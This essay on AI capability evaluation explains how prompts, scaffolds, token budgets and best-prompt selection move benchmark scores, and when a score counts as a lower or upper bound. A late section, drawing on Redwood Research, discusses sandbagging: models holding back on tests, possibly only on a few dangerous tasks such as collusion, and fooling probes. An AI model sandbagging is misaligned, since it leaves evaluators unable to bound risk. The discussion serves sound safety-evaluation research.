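Newer results are more favourable to the models. Borro and colleagues gave o1-mini a strategy describing the same unstack-and-rebuild method as Stechly and colleagues' prompt, and it scored 98% on tasks that start with blocks already in towers. But these tasks had only five or six blocks, so they did not test whether the model could apply the method to much taller stacks. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could write shortest plans for tasks with over 100 goal blocks when its prompt contained one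 solved example and no method. The failures that Stechly and colleagues found in 2024 are therefore poor evidence about what current models can learn from a prompt.

### Scores inflated by choosing the best prompt

A score can also mislead when neither the grader nor the prompt is at fault, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. Suppose that an evaluator tries 20 prompts, all with a true accuracy of 50%, and reports the highest score. If each prompt's score is subject to independent errors, the expected highest score is approximately:

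expected best = p + κ × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true accuracy, n is the number of questions, and the square root is the standard error of one score. κ is the average value of the largest of several random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for 20 draws. If the true accuracy is 50% and there are 20 draws, the standard error with 100 questions is 5 points, so the best score will be about 50 + 1.87 × 5, or 59%. With 600 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, and the best score will be about 54%.

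Evaluators normally test every prompt on the same questions, which reduces the inflation from picking the highest-scoring prompt. If the questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together. Only errors specific to each prompt affect which one scores highest, so if a fraction r of the error variance is shared across prompts, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r).

Hu and Tang (*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, 2026) studied models that rewrite instructions and keep the versions that score best. When they compared several rewrites with the current instruction on the same questions, errors specific to each rewrite made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in the measured gains, and the rest was shared among the rewrites. The table below therefore includes a case in which half of the error variance is shared. The true accuracy is 50% in every case.

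| Prompts tried | 100 questions, independent errors | 100 questions, half shared | 600 questions, independent errors | 600 questions, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.1% | 53.6% | 52.1% | 51.5% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 56.6% | 53.8% | 52.7% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Prompts differ in quality, so part of the winning prompt's lead is usually real. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share of its lead over the average candidate is s² / (s² + e²), where s is the spread of the true scores and e is the typical size of the prompt-specific error. If both are 5 points, half of the lead is real. If e falls to 2 points because the test has 600 questions, 86% is real. Selecting the best-scoring prompt is therefore a much smaller problem when prompts differ by tens of points, as they do on PlanBench, than when they differ by two or three.

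Small selection sets can still produce very large errors. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with only 16 selection questions, then scored the chosen prompts on 600 new questions. They used Qwen3.5-4B as the task model, and none of the tasks involved planning.

| Task | Gain on the 16 selection questions (points) | Gain on 600 new questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
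| Banking77 (sorting customer queries) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 selection questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. When Hu and Tang more than doubled GEPA's search budget on TREC with the small set, the overstatement rose from about 20 points to 26.5, while the real gain stayed at about 19 points.

Selection can also make it seem that an optimiser missed a better prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines 12 optimiser runs on detecting toxic text in several languages. On average, the candidate prompt with the best test score appeared to beat the optimiser's chosen prompt by 2.1 points, but the difference was −0.1 points after a correction for selection. An evaluator who relied on the uncorrected figure would have overestimated the remaining elicitation gap.

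### Why a fresh test set removes the inflation

Luck on the selection questions doesn't carry over to new ones, so the winning prompt in the example above would average 50% on a fresh test set. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that a fresh test set is necessary even though the model learns nothing from the selection questions. The bias comes from the evaluator's choice between prompts.

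The fresh set has to be large enough to measure the gain precisely. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. The set also has to stay fresh. If an evaluator revises the prompt after seeing the test score and tests it again on the same questions, the test set becomes another development set.

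When tasks are scarce, an evaluator can use each one both to choose prompts and to score them, at different times. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split the questions in half, use one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and average the results. They tested this on mathematics and law questions with 11 models. The winning prompt's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than their reference value. Selection bias doesn't account for all of that difference, because the reference value is weighted across several prompts, while the winning score comes from only one.

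A fresh test set gives an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy with the chosen prompt under the chosen grading rule. It doesn't correct for a lenient rule or a method supplied in the prompt, because both raise scores on new questions as well as old ones. When many prompts are scored on the same questions, the highest score is on average above the true accuracy for that prompt, so it isn't a lower bound. A score of 54% on 600 fresh questions has a standard error of 2 points. Subtracting two standard errors gives 50%, a reasonable lower bound on the model's accuracy with that prompt on tasks of the same kind.

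## Do stronger models and agents still depend on the prompt?

The strongest recent models can plan well with an ordinary prompt. One now scores so high on PlanBench that a better prompt could add only two or three points. On longer tasks, scores still vary by tens of points depending on the evaluator's setup, but much of that variation comes from the scaffold, the reasoning setting and the token budget rather than the prompt's wording.

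### Planning with one ordinary prompt

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, results updated in 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave seven models 360 new planning tasks. The tasks cover eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 45 in each, and are much harder than PlanBench's. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions, while the new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 actions.

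Every model received the same kind of prompt, containing the domain and the task in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common pitfalls. These included using actions that don't exist in the domain and using actions when they aren't legal. The prompt did not explain how to solve the kind of task being tested. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and the validator VAL accepted any valid plan.

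The researchers also ran an obfuscated version of every task, with random strings in place of all the names. The last row of the table shows Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three conventional planning programs in the study.

| Model or program | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
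| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which is close to a tie because the difference is less than one standard error (about 13 tasks, treating the two results as separate samples). Gemini did better on tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, solving 44 of 45 to Scorpion Maidu's 23, but worse on tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, solving 16 of 45 to Scorpion Maidu's 31.

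The losses in the last column show how far each model relied on familiar names, which are part of a prompt's wording, but they are not elicitation gaps. In 2023, GPT-4 lost 94% of the Blocksworld tasks it had solved when random names replaced the ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 5.7%, on much harder tasks.

Recognising the puzzles doesn't seem to explain why Gemini lost so few tasks to obfuscation. Its reasoning shows that it often identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone and never identified the other four, yet it solved seven fewer tasks in total in each group of four. It also used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks, which Corrêa and colleagues interpret as extra computation to make up for the missing names. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so a higher limit might have reduced the loss.

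The study used only one prompt design, which the researchers kept from earlier work so that results would be comparable. It therefore doesn't measure an elicitation gap. It does set a limit on the gap, because no score can exceed 100%:

gap ≤ 100% − S(p₀)

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, a domain about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, so no other prompt could have improved its score. It solved 36% of the rover tasks, where another prompt could have added anywhere from 0 to 64 points. A model can therefore become less dependent on the prompt just by solving nearly every task, and the dependence may return on a harder test.

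### Adding a conventional planner

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares a plain prompt with a system that combines several model calls and a conventional planner. The model first translates the English task into PDDL, and the planner searches for a plan. If the planner or a validator reports a problem, further model calls revise the PDDL for up to four rounds. The model then translates the plan into English.

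These are the percentages of PlanBench tasks solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems in each domain:

| PlanBench domain | GPT-5.4, plain prompt | GPT-5.4, full system | Gemini 3 Flash, plain prompt | Gemini 3 Flash, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocksworld, obfuscated | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
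| Logistics, obfuscated | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Average | 27.8 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |

The system raised GPT-5.4's average by about 70 points and left Gemini 3 Flash's almost unchanged. Gemini could gain at most 2.4 points over its score without the system, so this test can't show whether the system would help it on harder problems.

The GPT-5.4 comparison changes far more than wording. The conventional planner does the searching, so the system's score is mainly evidence that GPT-5.4 can write a correct PDDL description of the task. The 70 points count towards an elicitation gap only if the set of methods includes an external planner.

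GPT-5.4's plain score is also surprisingly low, given that GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6% on PlanBench with a plain prompt. The reasoning setting may explain this. In its developer guide, *Using GPT-5.4*, OpenAI says the model's default reasoning effort is "none". It warns that "prompting is important" at this setting and advises developers to ask the model to think or outline its steps before it answers. La Malfa and colleagues don't report which setting they used. If they kept the default, a higher setting or a request to reason step by step might have produced much of the gain without a planner.

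GPT-5-mini also graded the answers, by comparing them with reference plans, which is less reliable than using a validator. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores for a single PlanBench domain varied by up to 10 points. This variation is too small to explain GPT-5.4's gains of 51 to 93 points.

The system lowered some scores. La Malfa and colleagues tested models on Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes to target squares, set in corridors 90 to 100 squares long. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% of these with a plain prompt but only 20% with the system, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%. GPT-5 improved from 34% to 40%.

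Wording may still matter a lot when the prompt leaves out a convention that the grader assumes. On a trip-planning test, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% with a plain prompt and 3.3% with the planning system, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% with either. The answer key counts a travel day towards the stay in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only towards the stay in the departure city. If GPT-5.4 did the same, one sentence in the prompt explaining this rule might have helped it more than the planning system did.

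### Scaffolds that discard the model's reasoning

An agent's score also depends on how much of its earlier work the scaffold preserves from one step to the next. This effect can be large on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, then plan how to win. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed.

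GPT-5.6 Sol initially did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the official scaffold. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part.

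OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their published scores suggest, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

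| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points with the standard scaffold, but by about 3 with the adapter. More reasoning before each move may partly make up for the loss of earlier reasoning, which would explain why effort mattered more with the standard scaffold. The adapter runs cost less at every setting, so a larger budget doesn't explain their higher scores.

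The difference was smaller but still large for the next version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize reported that it scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

The choice of scaffold can change which model looks better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, just below GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Mowshowitz puts Fable at 79% in the standard setup, above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%.

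ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result because they measure different things. The standard scaffold gives every model the same interface, but it doesn't elicit their abilities equally well if some models rely more than others on reasoning that the scaffold deletes. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. A safety evaluator who wants to know what users could get out of a model needs the adapter result.

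### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the preregistered prediction that better models depend less on their scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times with each of three scaffolds.

In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In planner-actor-rater, the same model plans the next steps, carries them out with tools and checks the answer, switching between these roles. In planner-then-executor, it writes a full plan without using tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt.

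The table shows accuracy on the harder questions. The last two columns give the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold. All figures exclude 314 runs affected by a fault in the software connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, harder questions (points) | Gap, easier questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 25 |
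| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

On the easier questions, the gap shrinks as predicted, from 25 points for the weakest of the three Claude models to 3 for the strongest. But on the harder questions, Opus has the largest gap of all. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

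The size of Opus's gap is uncertain, though, because the software fault affected many of its runs with the two planning scaffolds but none of its ReAct runs. If the failed runs count as wrong answers, the gap on the harder questions falls from 28 points to 14.

ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and a text editor. The cleanest comparison is therefore between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools. On the harder questions, their scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. By this measure, the stronger Claude models depended less on the scaffold. An evaluator might still use either of the setups behind Opus's 28-point gap, but the tools may account for much of that gap.

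Starace also ran all five models with their reasoning modes off to limit costs. With reasoning on, a model might plan on its own under any scaffold, and the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller.

The comparison between the two planning scaffolds doesn't depend on ReAct's tools. Planner-then-executor was better for Gemini and GPT-5.5 but halved Haiku's score, so an evaluator can't assume that the best scaffold for one model will suit another. On logic puzzles, prompts from RLPE's trained writer likewise did little for models outside the family it had trained with.

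### Token budgets and when an agent stops

An agent may also fail because the evaluator stops it too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests that varied how many tokens an agent could use on a task. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. In AISI's own set of short cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens.

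AISI also estimated the models' time horizon on these cybersecurity tasks, meaning how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The wording of the prompt played no part in this large elicitation gap.

AISI found that the smallest number of tokens used in a successful attempt at a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. An hour-long task took millions of tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. But tokens were not the only limit on the time horizon. It grew only sevenfold when the budget grew 20-fold, while direct proportion between tokens and human time would have allowed tasks about 20 times as long.

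Newer models gained more from a larger token budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This is stronger evidence than the GAIA results that the gap can grow as models improve, because only the budget changes here.

More tokens don't help with every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A model can also check a plan by replaying it against the rules, so planning may benefit too, but AISI didn't test planning.

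A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it well. In a June 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve the prompt of a poem-writing model so that a judge with hidden preferences would like the poems. It could ask the judge for a limited number of ratings. As the limit rose, it used a smaller share of the ratings it was allowed.

The researchers roughly doubled Opus's final scores at every budget by giving it general advice and changing the scaffold. In the new scaffold, whenever the agent submitted an answer, a fresh copy took over with the saved prompt, a summary and all the earlier results. Demanding more effort worked less well. When the scaffold answered each submission with an instruction to work harder, 13 of 15 agents eventually said they had run out of useful ideas or could improve no further, with more than half of their ratings left on average. When agents had to use 95%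 of their ratings before finishing, they wasted many retesting old prompts in large batches.

Wording had a large effect here. A short note told the agent that it could learn the judge's preferences from the ratings and that a near-perfect score was possible. With 1,000 ratings available, adding only this note raised GPT-5.5's normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412. Opus also improved with the note, without using more ratings. The note didn't describe the judge's preferences, but it did reveal that a very good answer exists, which an evaluator might not know about an unsolved problem. The gain may therefore come partly from new information.

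### Where wording still matters

Among recent models, wording changed planning scores most in experiments that limited or turned off the model's built-in reasoning. Examples include the gains of gpt-oss-20b on PlanBench and of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the liquid-mixing tasks. GPT-5.4's low plain score on PlanBench may be another.

A likely explanation is that models that reason at length already do much of what these prompts ask for. But none of these experiments compared the same prompts with reasoning on and off. If this explanation is right, an optimised prompt should beat PlanBench's official query by less at high reasoning effort than at low effort.

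The effect of wording seems to have shrunk most on fully specified tasks that a model can solve in one answer after long reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with random names are the best evidence for this. Wording can still matter when the prompt omits a rule the grader uses, or when an agent has to judge whether further work is worthwhile.

For agents that act over many steps, an evaluator who changes only the prompt may miss most of the gap between measured and actual ability. The standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold deletes the model's private reasoning regardless of the prompt. Changing the scaffold would raise GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort, even if a search over prompts found no improvement.

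## Is a benchmark score a lower bound, an upper bound or neither?

A benchmark score is normally a lower bound on a model's ability. Success with one prompt can show that the model is able to do a task, but a model that fails with every prompt tested might still succeed with another. The score is an upper bound only if the evaluator assumes that no untried prompt would raise it. Ranking two models is even harder, because the same prompt may bring out more of one model's ability than of the other's.

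### What a successful prompt shows

S* is the highest score that any method in a stated set M can reach. If M includes the evaluator's prompt p, that prompt's score S(p) is a lower bound on S*. A measured score, minus an allowance for sampling error, supports this bound if the test set is fresh and the grader accepts only answers that demonstrate the ability.

gpt-oss-20b scored 5% with PlanBench's official query and averaged 58% with Claude Opus 5's prompts. Allowing for two standard errors, the first score shows that the model can solve at least about 3% of the tasks, and the second raises that lower bound to about 54%. Both bounds are correct, but the one from the official query is so low that it is nearly useless.

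### Why failures don't add up to an upper bound

An evaluator can claim that S* is at most 60% only if S(m) is at most 60% for every method m in the set. Testing 20 prompts can establish this only for those 20. Testing every prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

Random sampling helps less than one might expect. Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts at random from some source, and none of them lifts the model above 60%. With 95% confidence, the share of prompts from that source that would do so is below:

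1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 prompts fail, the evaluator can be fairly confident that less than 1% of prompts from that source would succeed. But if the share is just under 1%, a user who tries another 300 has about a 95% chance of finding one that does. The user may also have a better source of prompts. On PlanBench, the task model averaged about 22% with prompts from the untrained Qwen writer, and sampling many more of them might never have shown that the same model could reach 58%.

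A few upper bounds need no assumption about untried prompts. If a model can write at most 500 tokens, no prompt will get it to write out a plan of 1,000 separate actions. Limits like this seldom settle the question an evaluator cares about, so in practice upper bounds rest on two assumptions:

- The evaluator searched for good prompts and other methods at least as hard as any user will.
- The model was not holding back during the test.

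If the evaluator searched hard for good prompts and the model did not hold back, the best score found, plus an allowance for sampling error, is an upper bound on what users will get. Running only PlanBench's official query does not count as a hard search. Even a thorough search does not give an upper bound if the model holds back, which researchers call sandbagging, because the model scores low on every prompt the evaluator tries and does better later.

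It is hard to show that a search was thorough enough. UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. So if a search worked well on one model, that is only weak evidence that the same search was enough for the next.

### What people could do with a model, and what it might do itself

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the two assumptions as separate problems. Redwood, which studies how to use untrusted AI models safely, defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper bound on how dangerous a model will be in a particular deployment. The evaluator chooses a measure of risk, builds a test task that resembles the dangerous one, elicits the model's best performance on it and extrapolates to the real risk. During elicitation, the evaluator replaces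 whatever can't be trusted with a stand-in at least as dangerous.

In "human-bounding" elicitation, the stand-in is a red team, a group that acts as hostile users and prompts the model, builds scaffolds for it or trains it further. In "generalization-bounding" elicitation, the stand-in is a pessimistic version of the model itself, which covers the possibility that something during use will bring out behaviour that the tests did not.

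Redwood considers it fairly simple to compare a red team with potential attackers, because this only requires comparing their labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the group of all lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse the model. But the comparison holds only while the deployment stays the same. Scaffolds and training methods improve, and Redwood doubts that any developer could assemble a team to match the whole machine learning research community. It suggests forecasting these improvements or rerunning the tests as new methods appear.

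Rerunning the tests works as long as the developer keeps control of the model and can respond to a worse result. It works much less well for a model with public weights, such as gpt-oss-20b. Evaluators who tested that model when it came out in August 2025 could not have asked Claude Opus 5 to write their prompts, and OpenAI can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

The post expresses more doubt about bounding the model's own behaviour. One common method is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with every request. A model might underperform because it is sandbagging, is averse to harmful tasks, or imitates what a human would write instead of working out the best answer. Helpful-only training should remove any of these habits that show up across many tasks, as an aversion to harm probably would. It could fail to remove sandbagging that occurs only on the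 few tasks that matter most, so the developer has to argue separately that this is unlikely.

Redwood lists three kinds of evidence for that argument. The model may be unable to think of sandbagging as a strategy, its scores may follow the trend from earlier models, and it may do worse on harder problems in the usual way. A model that sandbags on only a few tasks may produce an odd pattern of scores, but training has more chances to remove the behavior if the model sandbags on many.

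This reasoning requires evaluators to know what a normal score looks like. They have a fair idea for Blocksworld, where they would notice if a model could arrange 20 blocks but not five. It's much less clear how well a model should be able to fool a probe that reads its hidden states, which is one of Redwood's examples. According to the post, the models of its time also weren't capable of targeted sandbagging. But it was written when RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills published in late 2024, was new, and the same shouldn't be assumed of the models of late 2026.

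Further training on the dangerous task is a stronger check than prompting, but it can also miss selective sandbagging. Redwood gives the example of a developer who trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five, one of which is colluding with another model. If the model sandbags only on that task, training never corrects it, and the low test score doesn't show that the model can't collude.

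### Why two lower bounds don't rank two models

Suppose that model A scores 60% and model B scores 50% under the same prompt. The difference between their best reachable scores is:

S*(A) − S*(B) = [S(A) − S(B)] + [gap(A) − gap(B)]

If the two elicitation gaps are equal, the measured ranking is right even though both scores are too low. If B's gap is more than 10 points larger than A's, the true ranking is the reverse of the measured one. An evaluator who knows only the measured scores can't rule this out.

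With evidence about the size of the gaps, an evaluator can replace each score with an interval. In this invented example, the evaluator is confident that A's gap is at most 10 points and has one of two views about B's gap.

| Model | Measured score | Largest plausible gap (points) | Range for the best reachable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 | 60% to 70% |
| B, if few people have tried to improve its prompt | 50% | 25 | 50% to 75% |
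| B, if many people have tried | 50% | 8 | 50% to 58% |

With 25 points of uncertainty, B's range overlaps A's, and either model could be better. With 8 points, all of B's range lies below A's, so A is better. Ranking two models therefore requires a lower bound for the better model and an upper bound for the worse one, and the upper bound again depends on the assumptions about search and sandbagging.

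An evaluator can avoid this difficulty by asking a narrower question. *DSPy* (2023), which introduced a programming framework for optimising prompts, calls the question of how language models compare on a benchmark "underspecified". It proposes asking instead how they compare when they run a stated program, optimised by a stated method. The answer is reproducible, but it describes the models' performance under those conditions, not their best possible scores.

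### How much rankings change under optimised prompts

Two studies ranked the same models before and after improving their prompts. Neither included a planning test.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, compared five models from 2024, which they call A to E for reasons of confidentiality. They used eight datasets. Three are public tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and five come from the software company SAP, with tasks such as extracting data from delivery notes. TextGrad optimised the instructions for each model separately, with GPT-4o writing the criticism. These are the results on 300 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark:

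| Model | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3% | 2 | 82.0% | 5 |
| B | 85.0% | 1 | 89.7% | 2 |
| C | 80.7% | 5 | 85.7% | 4 |
| D | 81.3% | 3 (tied) | 93.0% | 1 |
| E | 81.3% | 3 (tied) | 88.7% | 3 |

To measure how far a ranking changed, Sadjoli and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It counts the pairs of models that keep their order, subtracts the pairs that switch, and divides by the number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. Five models make ten pairs. Here one pair was tied at the start, five kept their order and four switched:

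τ = (5 − 4) / √(9 × 10) ≈ 0.11

Tau averaged 0.23 across the eight datasets. It was 0.95 for sorting requests to a digital assistant, where only a tie changed. For answering questions as a product consultant, it was −0.40, and model C fell from first place to last. With MIPRO, which also selects solved examples for the prompt, tau averaged 0.36 on the three public datasets.

These figures exaggerate the effect of the optimised prompts, because many of the models were almost tied before optimisation. On GSM8K, first and last place were 13 problems apart out of 300, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. Running the original prompts on new problems might also have changed the ranking. The consultancy test had only 74 questions, and four of the five models started within 2.4 points of one another.

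Other changes are too large to be noise. On the delivery notes, model B rose from 24.6% to 73.1%, and from last place to second, after the optimised prompt stopped it from returning empty values. Model D also rose from 81.3% to 93.0% on GSM8K, but some of that gain came from correcting a formatting fault. The grader took the last number in a reply as the answer. In one case, model D gave the correct answer, that 91 trees were left "after 10 years", and the grader took 10 as the answer. The optimised prompt included an instruction to put the final answer at the end.

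Two of the eight datasets deserve less weight. The dataset for turning requests into database queries has only 56 examples, and the test used all of them, including some the optimiser had trained on. The published scores for the general-knowledge test under optimised prompts are identical to those for GSM8K, which looks like a copying error.

The second study, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025), covers more questions and reports error margins. It tests six models on seven benchmarks, three general and four medical, from HELM, a suite with public leaderboards that normally gives every model the same fixed prompt. It compares HELM's standard prompt with four alternatives built in DSPy: a reformatted version of the standard prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and two that an optimiser had improved.

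Using each model's best result raised scores by 6 points on average. The gains ranged from 2.3 points for o3 Mini, the only reasoning model in the group, to 12.6 for the small Qwen3 4B. The rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. An earlier version of the study, with four of the six models, found changes on three. Adding models makes a change in ranking more likely, because six models form 15 pairs that could switch order and four models form only six.

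The table shows some of the pairs whose order changed. Each score has a 95% margin of about 2 to 3 points either way. In MedCalc-Bench, the model calculates a medical value from a patient's notes.

| Benchmark | Models | Standard prompt | Best prompt for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1% / 76.3% | 78.4% / 80.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0% / 81.1% | 84.2% / 90.7% |
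| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% / 21.0% | 34.7% / 35.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B / Qwen3 4B | 64.7% / 44.9% | 68.5% / 68.6% |

None of these pairs had one model clearly ahead with the standard prompt and the other clearly ahead with better prompts. o3 Mini and Claude swapped places on MMLU-Pro, but their error margins overlap under both conditions, so the reversal could be chance. The large leads that disappeared are better evidence. With the standard prompt, o3 Mini was 13 points ahead of Claude on MedCalc-Bench, and Llama was 20 points ahead of a model with about an eighteenth as many parameters on MMLU-Pro. Both pairs were level with better prompts.

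Almost all of the improvement came from asking the models to reason. Across models and benchmarks, the average score was 60.5% with the standard prompt, 66.2% with a request to reason step by step and 66.3% with the optimisers. HELM's standard prompt doesn't ask for reasoning, but o3 Mini reasons anyway. Its early lead on MedCalc-Bench was therefore largely due to the other models not being asked to reason, a difference that one added instruction could remove.

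Optimised scores are lower bounds too, so they don't establish which model is better either. Aali and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro by 75.3% to 68.7% when the optimiser MIPROv2 wrote the prompts. When GEPA wrote them, GPT-4o led by 73.2% to 69.5%, although a lead of that size could be noise.

There is evidence that a prompt can change the gap between two models' planning scores. On the liquid-mixing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 3.5 points with ordinary chain-of-thought and by 16 with the means-ends prompt. An evaluator who used only chain-of-thought might have called the two models equal.

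### What safety frameworks require before a developer rules out an ability

A developer that declares a model safe because it lacks a dangerous ability is claiming an upper bound. OpenAI makes such a claim in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) when it states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the "High" capability threshold in AI self-improvement. It treats all three as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but this doesn't require an upper bound, since a developer can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution. OpenAI took a similar approach to a later model, Astra, when it concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities.

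OpenAI's general policy on such risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. AI Lab Watch, which monitors developers' safety practices, accepts this but objects that the purpose of these tests is to find an upper bound. OpenAI's wording is logically correct, but it doesn't explain how the company can justify saying that a model is below a threshold.

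Developers that follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) have to defend an upper bound on a model's capabilities. For the main risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, they must define levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Code lists long-horizon planning as a possible source of large-scale risk. Following the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

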